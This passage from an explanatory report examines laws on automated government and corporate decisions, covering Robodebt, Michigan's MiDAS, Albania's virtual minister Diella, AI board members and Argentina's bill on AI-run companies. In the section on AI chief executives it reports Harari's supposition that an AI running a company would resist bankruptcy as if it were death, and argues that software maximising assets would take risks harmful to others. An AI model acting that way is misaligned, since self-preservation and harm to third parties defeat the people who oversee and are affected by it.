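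Undoing a single decision can be harder than ending the arrangement. Section 495B of the Migration Act lets the minister replace a decision that a program made while malfunctioning, but only with one more favourable to the applicant. The minister cannot use the section if the program worked as designed, even if the design was bad.

Officials have read these powers broadly. In 2012 Senator Michaelia Cash asked what authority the immigration department had for relying on a computer program in SkillSelect, its system for inviting skilled workers to apply for visas. Parliament of Australia's *Question Taken on Notice* (2012) records the answer that section 495A covers the invitations because issuing them is one of the minister's powers under migration law.

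The department says in The Koala News' *Home Affairs confirms computer-assisted processing used in student visa system* that computers have helped to assess visa applications for more than 20 years, including in decisions to grant visas, but that a human officer always makes the decision to refuse one. This is a sensible division, because a wrongly granted visa rarely harms the person who applied for it. But section 495A does not require it, so a later government could let the program refuse visas too without asking Parliament to change that section.

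The words "any purposes" also cover decisions that depend on judgment. iTnews' *Gov asked to explain automated decision plans in migration, biosecurity* reports that a parliamentary committee asked the then home affairs minister, Clare O'Neil, to promise that a planned tool would not fully automate discretionary decisions. The committee was concerned that a program would apply preset criteria inflexibly where someone is legally expected to consider each case on its merits.

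### Germany's rule on discretion

Since 2017, section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has allowed authorities to fully automate a binding decision only if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of judgment. Discretion is the freedom to choose what to do once the legal conditions are met, such as whether to waive a tax debt. A margin of judgment is room to decide whether a vague condition is met, such as whether a candidate is suitable for a post.

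These laws are used mainly for income tax. The tax code allows computers to issue assessments, but a taxpayer with an unusual case can send the return to an official by explaining the case in a free-text field. The Administrative Procedure Act requires authorities that use automatic systems to consider relevant facts that the program would miss.

The German rule seems clearly better than "any purposes", but it binds only authorities, not the legislature, which can later pass a law that permits more. It also rests on the assumption that a decision without discretion is safe to automate. Whether somebody earned A$500 in a particular fortnight is a question of fact that requires no discretion, yet an Australian program got it wrong on an enormous scale.

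### Does a decision need a mental process?

If no statute says that a computer's output counts as someone's decision, a court may have to determine whether anyone made a decision. This happened in the case of an Australian taxpayer named Pintarich, who had asked the tax office to waive the interest on a large debt. In December 2014 an officer typed some details into a template, and a computer produced a letter saying that a payment of about A$839,000 would clear the debt, including interest. Pintarich paid, but the tax office later told him that the letter was a mistake and that he still owed interest.

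In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), two of the three judges on the Federal Court's appeal bench sided with the tax office. They held that a decision normally involves both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it. The officer had never considered whether to waive the interest, so nobody had reached the conclusion stated in the letter.

The third judge, Duncan Kerr, disagreed. He thought automated systems were making it outdated to expect a human mind behind every decision. He also thought it would undermine administrative law if an authority could send out what looked like a decision and then disown it because of what an officer had or hadn't thought.

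The majority's view protects public revenue, because without it an error in a software template could waive millions in tax. But it gives citizens no way to tell a real decision from an accidental one, since both arrive on the same letterhead. It could also make automated refusals harder to challenge, because Australia's main judicial review statute applies to "decisions", and an output with no mental process behind it might not be one. Clauses such as section 6A avoid the problem by attributing the decision to the secretary, whether or not anyone thought about it.

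### The European right to a human decision

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A French law of 1978 already contained a version of this right.

The article has three exceptions. An organisation may automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards. Under the first two, the person can insist on human intervention, give their view and contest the result. Governments are most likely to use the third. A state can pass a law that lets a computer decide, as Germany did for tax.

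The word "solely" is a weakness, since an office could avoid the rule by having an employee approve every computer decision without reviewing it. The EU's Court of Justice partly closed this gap in December 2023, in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score is an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to do business with the person. The ruling in effect accounts for automation bias, because it makes the computer's influence on the decision relevant, as well as who makes the decision final.

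Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU and then loosened it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. An organisation may now fully automate most significant decisions if it tells the person about the decision and lets them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. A stricter rule remains for decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. The act counts a decision as fully automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement".

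| Law | When a computer may decide alone | What the person affected can ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Australia, sections 495A and 6A | Wherever the minister or secretary may decide | Whatever review the statute in question provides |
| Germany, section 35a | Where a legal provision permits it and leaves no discretion or margin of judgment | The ordinary objection and appeal |
| EU, Article 22 | For a contract, with explicit consent, or under a law with safeguards | Human intervention in contract and consent cases, and otherwise the safeguards in that law |
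| UK, since the 2025 act | In most cases, with stricter limits on sensitive data | Information, human intervention and a chance to contest the result |

Under the British change, people who want human judgment must ask for it after a computer has made the decision. Supporters can reasonably say that most automated decisions are routine and that anyone who objects can still reach a person, but people can't ask if nobody has told them that a computer made the decision. In March 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office, the British data regulator, reported on its dealings with more than 30 employers. Most did not recognise that they were making solely automated decisions without the required safeguards.

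### How Robodebt turned an average into a debt

Robodebt is the popular name for an Australian government scheme to recover supposed welfare overpayments. It began with pilots in 2015, went fully online in September 2016 and relied on averaged income until November 2019. A royal commission reported on it in July 2023, and Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces the commission's overview.

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office had only the totals employers reported, which could cover periods as long as a full financial year. Robodebt compared the employer's total with the fortnightly earnings the person had declared. If they differed, it told the person to explain the difference online. If the person did not reply, could not explain the difference or confirmed the employer's total, Robodebt divided that total evenly among the fortnights in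 the period and recalculated the benefit.

Suppose a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and lives on a benefit for the next 13. Her earnings for the year are A$13,000, an average of A$500 a fortnight. For simplicity, suppose the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100.

| Per fortnight | First 13 fortnights | Next 13 fortnights |
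|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$1,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged earnings | A$500 | A$500 |
| Benefit she received | None claimed | A$500 |
| Benefit due on the averaged earnings | None claimed | A$300 |
| False overpayment | None | A$200 |

Although she had declared everything correctly and owed nothing, the program would calculate a debt of A$2,600. The scheme's 10% penalty, called a "recovery fee", would raise it to A$2,860.

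Averaging gives the right answer for people who earn the same amount all year, or whose employer reported the exact dates of a steady job. Many people on benefits are in neither position. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the royal commission, pointed out in Austaxpolicy that averaging worked particularly badly for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

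Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* describes how the program could also collect debts. People still on benefits had 28 days to arrange repayment, after which the system automatically withheld part of their payments. For others, the department could send a garnishee notice, which ordered a bank or the tax office to hand over the person's money. Computers generated the vast majority of these notices. Private debt collectors pursued people who did not respond. Some people who received debts died by suicide.

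Before Robodebt, officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those most likely to involve an overpayment and asking employers for details. From September 2016, the new system sent 20,000 notices a week. The savings depended on keeping staff out of the process, so the designers left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters to make people use the website.

The department had good reason to expect that averaging would decide most cases, because only about 40% of people made contact in the pilots. By late January 2017, averaging had decided the cases of 76% of those who had gone through the online system, or 99,404 people.

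Staff could formally catch mistakes, but a worker told a journalist that month that officers were not allowed to check the automated results against evidence people had already supplied. The government called the whistleblower's claims incorrect. The commission rejected that response, noting that the department had itself recognised the need for a manual check.

### What the law had authorised

Section 6A let a computer make only decisions that the secretary could make. Under the Social Security Act, a debt depended on actual fortnightly income, so an average could not prove one without other evidence. Relying on the average alone broke the law whether a computer or a clerk calculated it.

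In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, had warned officials that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. A brief that the minister signed in February 2015 noted that the law would need to change. But the proposal that went to Cabinet the following month stated that no legislation was needed and did not mention averaging.

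The National Anti-Corruption Commission later investigated how the warning had disappeared. Its report, *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), found that Mark Withnell, a manager at the Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, had intentionally misled Social Services officers while they were preparing the Cabinet submission. It also found that Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman in 2017. The commission classed both as serious corrupt conduct but referred neither for prosecution because there was too little admissible evidence to prove an offence. It cleared the other four people it investigated, including Scott Morrison, who was social services minister in early 2015 and later became prime minister.

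A ban on automating discretionary decisions, like Germany's, would not have caught the error, because the program exercised no discretion. Germany's requirement of a specific legal basis might have helped a little, if only by giving legislators a chance to ask how the calculation worked. The scheme had no legal authority for its method, and officials went ahead anyway. The computer mattered because it let them apply an unlawful method to hundreds of thousands of people before anyone could make them stop.

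### Three years of appeals

People could appeal against a Robodebt from the beginning, and some won. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions, set debts aside because an average could not by itself prove what anyone had earned. The department corrected those cases but kept using averages for everyone else. It did not appeal the tribunal's decisions, although an appeal might have produced an authoritative ruling. The tribunal's first-level decisions were unpublished, so other recipients could not cite them.

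Other checks failed too. In April 2017 the Ombudsman, relying on what departments had told him, concluded that the scheme's rules accurately reflected the law. A law firm advised in August 2018 that averaging was not allowed, but the advice stayed in draft and nobody acted on it. When Masterton took her case to the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated her debt as zero, hoping to end the case without a ruling.

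The scheme collapsed after the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, said in September 2019 that averages could not establish a debt without further evidence of steady income. In November, more than three years after the online launch, the government settled a second case, Amato, and the court declared that averaged income could not satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed.

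In 2020 the Australian government agreed to cancel A$1.751 billion in Robodebt debts, including A$746 million to be refunded to about 381,000 people who had already paid. That November it settled a class action, adding A$112 million in compensation, and in September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million. The scheme had more than 500,000 victims, according to the *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* from the office of the Prime Minister of Australia. Ministers had expected the budget package that contained the scheme to save A$1.7 billion over five years. The scheme instead cost the government A$565 million, according to AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023), a figure that predates the 2025 settlement.

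### MiDAS and automatic findings of fraud

Michigan's unemployment agency gave a computer the more serious power to find people guilty of fraud. The agency switched on the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013 and, until 2015, let it issue these findings without an employee's involvement.

MiDAS compared what unemployed people had declared with what employers had reported. In some cases it spread a worker's pay for a quarter evenly over the weeks of that quarter, making the same mistake as Robodebt on a smaller scale. When it found a discrepancy, it sent the person a questionnaire, often through their account on the agency's website, and allowed ten days for a reply. Many people had stopped looking at the account when their benefits ended. If someone didn't answer, or chose a multiple-choice answer that the program treated as incriminating, MiDAS recorded fraud.

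Fraud requires intent, and the records could not show what a person had intended. The program treated a failure to respond as proof of intent. Michigan law then allowed a penalty of up to four times the disputed benefits, plus interest. The agency took the money from wages and tax refunds, and some people first learned of the accusation when a refund did not arrive.

After a federal lawsuit and criticism from legislators, the agency went back over its findings. In a first batch of 22,427 automated cases, it reversed 93%. A fuller review published in 2017 separated cases by how the agency had decided them:

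| Who made the finding | Cases reviewed | Share found wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| The computer with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

That comes to roughly 34,000 false findings by the computer alone and another 10,000 in which an employee took some part. The two groups may have differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't measure exactly how much the employees helped. It suggests that human involvement made a large difference but was still a poor safeguard, since 44% of the fraud findings that involved an employee were wrong.

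Michigan's statute allowed the agency to punish people who intentionally misled it. The people who designed and approved the system chose to let a program infer intent from an unanswered questionnaire, which the statute did not require. Legislators have since required an employee to examine the facts and reach an independent conclusion before the agency finds fraud.

Grant Bauserman, whose tax refunds the agency had taken, sued in 2015 on behalf of people in his position. The agency argued that he had sued too late because the time limit ran from its finding of fraud. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court held that the time limit ran only from when the agency took his property. In July 2022 the same court ruled 4–3 that people could claim damages from the state for violating their right to due process under Michigan's constitution. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement that October, nine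 years after MiDAS came into use.

### When an appeal is a real check

Governments usually defend automated decisions by pointing to the right of appeal. An appeal can be a good safeguard if the person knows about the decision, understands the reasons, and can get a hearing before the harm is done. People often did not know that MiDAS had made a decision about them. Robodebt's notices did not explain how the debt was calculated, and people had to find payslips from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months.

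The timing of an appeal also matters. A person who can appeal before losing money has something close to a veto over a mistake, while one who must pay first may be unable to afford the wait. Under Australia's social security statute, the secretary "may continue payment" while the tribunal considers an appeal (Federal Register of Legislation, 2025). This helps, but it leaves the choice with the head of the department that made the decision.

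A successful appeal usually overrides only one decision, and the Robodebt cases show that it may do little to withdraw the authority behind that decision. A department that loses 50 appeals and keeps 50,000 debts would have little reason to change its program, particularly if nobody publishes the losses. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) therefore recommended that the replacement tribunal publish its significant first-level rulings on social security. It also proposed a consistent legal framework for automation, publication of the rules and algorithms so that independent experts could examine them, and a body with power to monitor and audit the systems. The Australian Government's *Government Response to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* accepted all the recommendations at least in principle.

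Some later systems appear to limit appeals even further. An opinion article in The New Daily (2026) describes an Australian program for which a human assessor interviews the applicant and enters the data but cannot override the result. The agency that runs disability support was planning a similar system to calculate people's support packages. According to the article, a reviewer in the department or at the tribunal can only order a new assessment, after which the program decides again.

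If that description is right, these programs have more authority over individual cases than Robodebt had, because a tribunal could set aside a Robodebt decision. The reviewer still has some influence, since different data may produce a different answer. One argument for the restriction is that assessors may override a formula unevenly, so that two people with the same needs get different help. But that argument holds only if the formula is right, and nobody hearing an appeal could act on evidence that it was wrong. Ministers could presumably restore the override, and Parliament certainly could, but either would have to change the system for everyone, and an applicant with an urgent need would have to wait.

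## AI systems named as ministers, directors and company managers

Albania presented an AI system called Diella as a minister in September 2025. Diella has an entry on the government's website but has apparently never awarded a contract. Firms in Hong Kong and Kazakhstan have announced AI board members, and Argentina's president has proposed companies that AI could run without human employees. All these announcements described more power than the law seems to have given the software. By contrast, an Australian welfare program can cut someone's payments even though it has no title.

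### How Albania appointed Diella

Diella began in January 2025 as a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the website where Albanians apply for official documents. On 11 September Prime Minister Edi Rama, who was about to start a fourth term, announced that it would join his cabinet and take charge of public procurement, the awarding of state contracts to private firms. According to Channels TV, the mayor of Tirana, once a close associate of Rama, had spent months in detention on suspicion of corruption in public contracts. Rama promised that tenders would become entirely free of corruption, which the European Union wants to see before it admits Albania.

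On 12 September, President Bajram Begaj signed the decree that made Rama prime minister. It also made him responsible for the "creation and functioning" of the virtual minister, Diella, according to the Manila Bulletin (2025). Three days later, Begaj appointed 16 ministers, and Diella was not among them. Euronews Albania's *President Begaj Decrees 16 Ministers of the Rama 4 Government* explains that Article 2 of the earlier decree already covered Diella. The president's office said that article gave the prime minister a specific function, according to Euronews Albania's *How Will the Appointment of the ‘Virtual Minister’ Be Carried Out?* The decree therefore delegated authority to Rama and none to Diella, although the Albanian Government website calls Diella "Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence".

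Opposition politicians called the arrangement unconstitutional. Albania's constitution requires a minister to be someone who could stand for parliament, which excludes software. Making Diella the prime minister's responsibility avoids that rule but leaves Diella without a minister's legal powers. The opposition also objected to the decree, according to the Albanian Times' *President signs decrees for Rama’s new cabinet and virtual minister*. Its leader, Sali Berisha, asked who would control Diella and said his party would go to the Constitutional Court. No ruling seems to have followed. A ruling against the title would change little, because Diella has no ministerial powers.

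On 18 September parliament watched a speech by Diella's avatar, a woman in traditional dress. Opposition members banged on their tables, and the session ended after 25 minutes. Fortune (2025) reported that they boycotted the vote on the cabinet's programme, which passed with 82 votes in the 140-seat chamber. The vote approved a programme of government, so it gave Diella no powers either.

### What Diella has done

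In Euronews Albania's *Rama Clarifies the Role of Virtual Minister Diella*, Rama said, "Diella does not make decisions — we decide for her!" He described its job as processing data quickly and giving answers. If officials may ignore those answers, Diella is at level 4 or below on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, as the medical program MYCIN was in the 1970s.

Most of Diella's recorded work has been as an assistant. By September 2025 it had handled 972,000 interactions, and 36,000 documents issued through e-Albania carried its digital seal. The seal probably shows only that a document came from the platform, not that the software decided whether someone was entitled to it. In November 2026 the government released a video message in which the avatar claimed more than 3 million interactions and 160,000 documents, according to 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të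 Përqendruara* (2026). The avatar described procurement as a task still to come.

Officials have given different start dates for that task. The economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, said on 7 October 2026 that AI would enter public procurement that autumn, according to the Albanian channel Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* (2026). An undated official release, the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, gives the target as the autumn of the following year.

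On 17 November Rama presented a new centralised purchasing system and announced a second AI system, Gjoni (Kokonozi, 2026, *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*). AI would analyse risks and prepare documents, and Diella would manage a virtual file on each business so that bidders no longer had to gather paperwork (Albeu, *Rama on the new procurement model*). Rama added that losing bidders could check every page by hand and that the process would not end on Diella's screen (Albeu, *After "Diella," "Gjoni" is created*). Fourteen months after the announcement, the government was describing AI's role as clerical and analytical work that people could inspect.

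Even in a clerical role, Diella can affect which firm wins a contract. If its file on a firm is wrong, or its risk analysis makes one bidder look suspicious, officials may simply accept the result. The software would then have power in practice, much as Michigan's MiDAS did in the fraud cases that staff nominally helped decide. A manual check would limit that power if the losing firm could see the file and the risk analysis, and had time to object before the state signed the contract.

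Diella's supporters argue that software has no relatives to favour, which matters in what Rama calls "a country of cousins". However, people with relatives still write its criteria and supply its data. El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa* (2026) reports that prosecutors put the director of the agency that built Diella, and her deputy, under house arrest in a case that includes allegations of rigged tenders. Another allegation is that members of the group kidnapped a technology businessman to make him withdraw from a tender. These accusations are not evidence that anyone tampered with Diella, but they make it harder to believe that replacing an official with a program removes the opportunity for corruption.

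The opposition asked whom the police would arrest if Diella contributed to a fraud, and suggested the programmer. The decree makes Rama responsible for how Diella functions, but this responsibility is political and does not make him guilty of a crime he knew nothing about. By contrast, when prosecutors accused the deputy prime minister, Belinda Balluku, of breaking the rules on equal treatment in tenders, the Constitutional Court barred her from her duties in February 2026.

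Rama could easily end Diella's role, and a private citizen, the actor Anila Bisha, has asked a court to suspend it. Shehu (2026) reports in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* that Bisha sued over the use of her face and voice for the avatar. According to the Tirana Times, she says her contract covered only the e-Albania assistant, and she wants the suspension to last until the court's final ruling. Diella was still appearing in government videos that November.

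### Software on company boards

In May 2014 Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong firm that invested in biotechnology, announced that a program called VITAL had joined its board with an equal vote. VITAL analysed young companies' finances, clinical trials and patents to predict which companies would succeed. Hong Kong law allows only people and, in some cases, other companies to be directors, so VITAL could not legally be a director or cast a binding vote. The firm later described it as an observer.

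VITAL may have had more influence than an observer usually does. Dmitry Kaminskiy, the managing partner, said that the human directors had agreed not to make an investment unless VITAL's analysis supported it. If they kept to this, the program had a veto, which gave it more power than a single vote would. But this was only an agreement among the directors, and they could have dropped it at their next meeting. VITAL also had no way to make the firm invest.

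In October 2025, Samruk-Kazyna, the state fund that owns much of Kazakhstan's energy and transport industry, announced that an AI system called SKAI had become an independent voting member of its board. According to the fund, SKAI was trained on its internal documents and past board decisions. Kazakhstan's general law on joint-stock companies allows only humans to sit on boards, so SKAI's vote is probably not legally binding unless the fund has a special legal basis that it has not explained. There seems to be no public example of a resolution that passed or failed because of SKAI.

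Even a binding vote would give SKAI little power. On a board of nine, one director decides the outcome only if the other eight split four to four. If those eight voted by tossing coins, this would happen 27% of the time. Real boards usually agree, so it would happen much less often. SKAI is likely to have more influence through the analysis that directors read before they vote, but that is advice, not executive power. The government owns the fund and could presumably remove SKAI at any time.

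### Argentina's bill on automated companies

Argentina's president, Javier Milei, has proposed going beyond board seats and letting software run entire companies. In May 2026, his government submitted a bill to replace a company law from 1972. On 4 June, he wrote in the Financial Times that the bill would create the "non-human corporation", a company operated by AI agents or robots, with human shareholders allowed but not required. PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* (2026) summarises his article.

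The government's draft, the Poder Ejecutivo Nacional's *Ley General de Sociedades* (2026), does not use that phrase to define an automated company (*sociedad automatizada*). Article 14 defines it as a company of any type that carries on its business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no employees or other human resources for its ordinary operation. The company must declare this in its statutes and put "Automatizada" in its name, and it "answers with its assets" for harm its AI does to others. So it remains an ordinary company with an added label, and the AI does not become a person or an owner.

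| | Milei's description | The bill |
|---|---|---|
| Owners | Human shareholders optional | One or more persons, who may be other companies |
| Management | AI agents or robots using independent judgment | AI may run ordinary operations, under a human administrator |
| Legal form | A new category of corporation | An existing type of company with a label |
| Harm to others | Limited liability | The company pays from its own assets, and courts can sometimes reach the owners |

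Under Article 1, a company exists when "one or more persons" agree to contribute to it. This conflicts with the claim in *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (Stanciuc, 2026) that AI agents could own a company with no shareholders at all. A person here can be another company, and Article 24 lets one single-owner company own another, so no human need be a direct shareholder. A chain of companies would normally still lead to people, and Milei said that companies would have to disclose their ultimate owners.

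The management rule contradicts Milei more plainly. In a story published by CNA in July 2026, Reuters reported that an automated company would need a human administrator to oversee its operations. The administrator could use AI to make decisions but would still have to supervise the outcome. Lawrence Cunningham, who directs a corporate governance centre at the University of Delaware, thought it would be "too wild a first step to dispense with human agency entirely". Diego Duprat, a law professor who helped write the bill, said automated companies already exist in some forms, such as supermarkets without cashiers.

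The bill also gives a legal form to decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs. Stanciuc reports that a DAO would need a human representative for any act that requires a person's signature, and a human promoter with unlimited liability for its obligations at formation. It would also have to identify its token holders. A government representative told Reuters that anonymous DAOs could continue outside the scheme but would not get its legal benefits.

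Congress has not passed the bill. The Senate's committee on general legislation first discussed it in June 2026 and returned to it in August, when the government's senators hoped to issue a report after one more meeting, according to La Nación's *Senado*. The committee held another hearing later that month, and its chair called one more to finish hearing the experts, according to El Día's *El Senado retomó debate sobre la reforma de la Ley de Sociedades*. In the latest report, from 27 September, Pessarini (2026) described the bill as still in committee in *Milei y su plan de crear un “laboratorio de impunidad artificial”*. A separate proposal in the lower house, the Cámara de Diputados' *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)*, would also allow automated companies, though its title refers to "human responsibility".

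### Can anyone punish an AI chief executive?

Limited liability means a company's owners can lose what they invested but do not have to pay the rest of its debts. Milei argues that AI-run companies can't exist without it, because software that uses its own judgment in unpredictable conditions will sometimes do harm that nobody planned. Few people would invest in such a company if they could lose their homes because of one mistake by the software. He compares the idea to the founding of the Dutch East India Company in 1602 and credits limited liability with making the Industrial Revolution possible.

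He also cites an American case, Sarcuni v. bZx DAO, in which users sued after a theft of cryptocurrency. In 2023 a federal court in California held that a DAO could count as a general partnership, whose members are each liable for all its debts. The ruling is a good reason to offer DAOs a proper legal form, but a weaker reason to create a new category of company, because investors in an Argentine company that uses AI can already limit their liability by choosing an ordinary corporate form.

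Yuval Noah Harari replied in the same newspaper. The Irish Times' *Argentina's AI chief executives are a scary thought* quotes his main objection, that it is "unclear what kind of sanctions could keep [an AI chief executive] in check". A court can imprison a human executive, who also has a life outside the company. Harari supposes that an AI would have only the company, would treat bankruptcy as death and would do anything to avoid it. Since corporations can own assets, go to court and give money to political causes, he fears that those run by AI could in effect rule a country's people.

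His claim about bankruptcy is speculative, since whether an AI would try to keep a company alive depends on its training and instructions. But the objection holds without it, because limited liability already caps what a company can lose. Suppose an automated company has $1 million and can take a risk with an even chance of earning $2 million or doing $20 million of damage. It can lose only its $1 million, so it gains $500,000 on average, while everyone together, including the company, loses an average of $9 million. A human manager may still refuse the risk out of conscience or fear of prison, but software told only to maximise the company's assets would take it.

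The bill partly addresses this. Article 3 lets a court disregard a company's separate legal status and make its owners or controllers pay if someone uses the company to break the law or frustrate other people's rights. The court can do this without having to find that anyone intended fraud. Article 17 lets a court dissolve a company whose main, continuing activity is criminal. Its administrators are then liable for its debts, and so are its owners unless they prove good faith. After an accident, though, an owner who acted honestly could lose no more than the investment. Ricardo Nissen, a former head of the agency that supervises companies in Buenos Aires, was therefore partly right, but he exaggerated when he told senators that the bill's main purpose was for business owners to answer for nothing.

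All of these remedies come after the harm, and a company with $10,000 can't compensate someone for a $1 million injury. Article 14 itself does not require insurance or a minimum amount of capital. When the United States capped the liability of nuclear plants in 1957, it also required their operators to carry insurance, and Argentina could require automated companies to carry it too.

Harari's objection therefore applies much more to the company Milei described than to the one in the bill, which has a human administrator whom a court can punish. How much this protects the public depends on what the administrator does. An administrator who reads the important contracts and can switch off the software is a real safeguard. If one person served as administrator for 50 companies whose agents made thousands of decisions a day, he would mainly take the blame for decisions he couldn't review.

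### Corporations as a precedent

The Irish Times replies to Harari differently, arguing that corporations already act as non-human intelligences. They pursue profit whatever the damage, and they have had legal powers for centuries. The Dutch East India Company could make treaties and wage war, and it slaughtered the people of the Banda Islands for refusing to trade only with it. If a corporation counts as a non-human agent, states granted one executive power, including power over life and death, 400 years before they could appoint an AI.

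The comparison is legally accurate. A corporation can own property, make contracts and sue in its own name, and its interests can differ from those of everyone who works for it. A large company can also be hard to control, since there may be no employee who understands everything it does.

A corporation has so far acted only through people or through machines that people started. Jan Pieterszoon Coen, governor-general of the Dutch East India Company, led the conquest of the Banda Islands in 1621, and his soldiers could have refused. The company's powers also came from a charter that expired unless the Dutch government renewed it. The government took over the failing company in the 1790s and let the charter lapse at the end of 1799. By the definition used for machines, the company had executive power without absolute autonomy, though the state took nearly two centuries to withdraw that power.

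People inside corporations can be punished too, though often they aren't. The Dutch East India Company reappointed Jan Pieterszoon Coen as governor-general in 1624, three years after he conquered the Banda Islands. Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion over the 737 MAX, but nobody went to prison. But in 2017 an American court sentenced the Volkswagen manager Oliver Schmidt to seven years for his part in the company's cheating on emissions tests.

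The precedent therefore supports Harari's argument more than it rebuts it. Legal control of corporations relies heavily on the people in them, who can refuse an order, report a crime or go to jail. Replacing those people with software would remove much of that restraint while leaving the corporation's legal powers in place. This is a reason to keep human administrators, though not to exclude AI from companies, since an AI that follows the law more reliably than the managers it replaces could do less harm.

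### Legal personhood for AI

Article 3 of the Argentine bill gives legal personality to the company, not to its software. Critics often say, wrongly, that the bill makes AI a legal person. Oscar Soria, the co-founder of a think tank, criticized it on this basis, telling Pessarini that doing so would be irresponsible, dangerous and perhaps humanity's last idea.

Legal personhood allows something to hold rights and duties under the law, but does not mean that it can think or act alone. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017 and appointed two human guardians to speak for it. An AI could have the same kind of status, with assets to compensate its victims and a person to act on its behalf. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested considering an "electronic" personality for the most sophisticated robots, mainly to settle who should pay for damage. By 2020 it had decided that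 AI did not need legal personality. Utah went further in 2024 and barred its officials from recognising AI as a legal person, although Reuters lists it among the American states with a framework for businesses to experiment with AI.

An AI might gain much the same powers without any such recognition. The American law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that someone could set up a limited liability company, bind it by contract to follow a program's decisions, and then resign as its only member. The program would then control a company with no owner, which would keep its property and its right to make contracts. This is harder in many American states, where a company must dissolve if it goes 90 days without a member. Enforcing that rule doesn't require anyone to understand the program or prove that it has done harm, but somebody has to notice that the last member has gone.

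## What the precedents imply for autonomous AI agents

An ownerless company like Bayern's could run on very simple software, because its contract would only have to bind it to a program's decisions. Most current proposals for giving software such powers concern AI agents, programs built on an AI model that plan and carry out several steps towards a goal. For example, someone might tell an agent to find a cheaper supplier and leave it to choose the websites, write the emails and compare the offers. Reactor trips, mines and trading programs never had this kind of freedom, so people disagree about whether their history is any guide to what agents would do with authority of their own.

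### Is AI the first tool that makes decisions?

Yuval Noah Harari thinks that AI differs from every earlier technology. Taylor (2023), in *‘Sapiens’ author says AI is an alien threat*, quotes him telling a London audience that AI is "the first tool in history that can make decisions by itself". He said that atom bombs could not decide anything and that a human decided to bomb Hiroshima. He repeated the contrast in an interview with the IMF, *Humankind's Comparative Advantage* (2024), and added that AI can also create new ideas. At Davos in January 2026, he argued that AI is an agent and not merely a tool, according to Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026). If he is right, experience with older machines seems to offer little help in controlling AI.

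Harari's claim is wrong if taken literally, because Samuel's checkers program weighed possible moves and chose one decades earlier. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh et al., 2025) mentions a much older candidate, a water clock that Ktesibios of Alexandria built in about 250 BC, with a regulator that kept the flow of water constant. The clock adjusted its own behaviour to its surroundings, but it made decisions only in the sense that a thermostat does, so the checkers program is the better counterexample. Harari's comparison with the atom bomb also favours his claim, because the bomb cannot choose a target, whereas a Patriot battery in automatic mode can.

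Harari could reply that Samuel's program could only play checkers, whereas one AI agent can both trade shares and write software. That difference is real, and probably the one he has in mind, but the precedents are still useful because many of the earlier failures had as much to do with people as with machines. People who supervise AI can also trust a mistaken display, as the Patriot crew did when it shot down a British Tornado, or miss signs of a fault, as Knight Capital's staff did when they ignored emails that pointed to the one in its trading program.

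Harari himself argues from a historical precedent, though it concerns how societies adapt rather than how machines behave. He told the London audience that people made terrible mistakes during the Industrial Revolution and needed a century or more of failed experiments to get things right, and that they may not survive doing the same with AI. He also pointed out that people who develop a technology don't have to deploy it, and deployment is usually when someone gives a machine authority.

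### Delegation as an old habit

The Oxford computer scientist Radanliev (2026), in *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence*, takes nearly the opposite view. He argues that people have long delegated authority to artefacts, and that AI worsens an old problem rather than creating a new one. His examples include Talos, the artificial guardian of Greek myth, who had a limited task and a single weak point; the Golem of Jewish folklore, a clay protector that people could deactivate; and the Jaquet-Droz Writer, a mechanical figure that could write. For each, he asks what authority people delegated, how they could interrupt it and where the arrangement failed.

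He finds limited mandates, overrides and a dependence on human supervision in all the precedents. He argues that when such an arrangement fails, the cause is poor governance. A machine can exercise delegated authority, but the people who designed and deployed it remain morally responsible.

The modern record partly supports him. Officials chose Robodebt's unlawful formula, and Boeing chose to let MCAS rely on one sensor. His own examples are weaker evidence because he selected each one to isolate a feature of delegation. He leaves out Frankenstein's creature and the robots of Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, which turn on the people who made them, because he says they belong to a later literary tradition. Some real machines don't fit the pattern either, since contact mines and immutable blockchain programs have no override.

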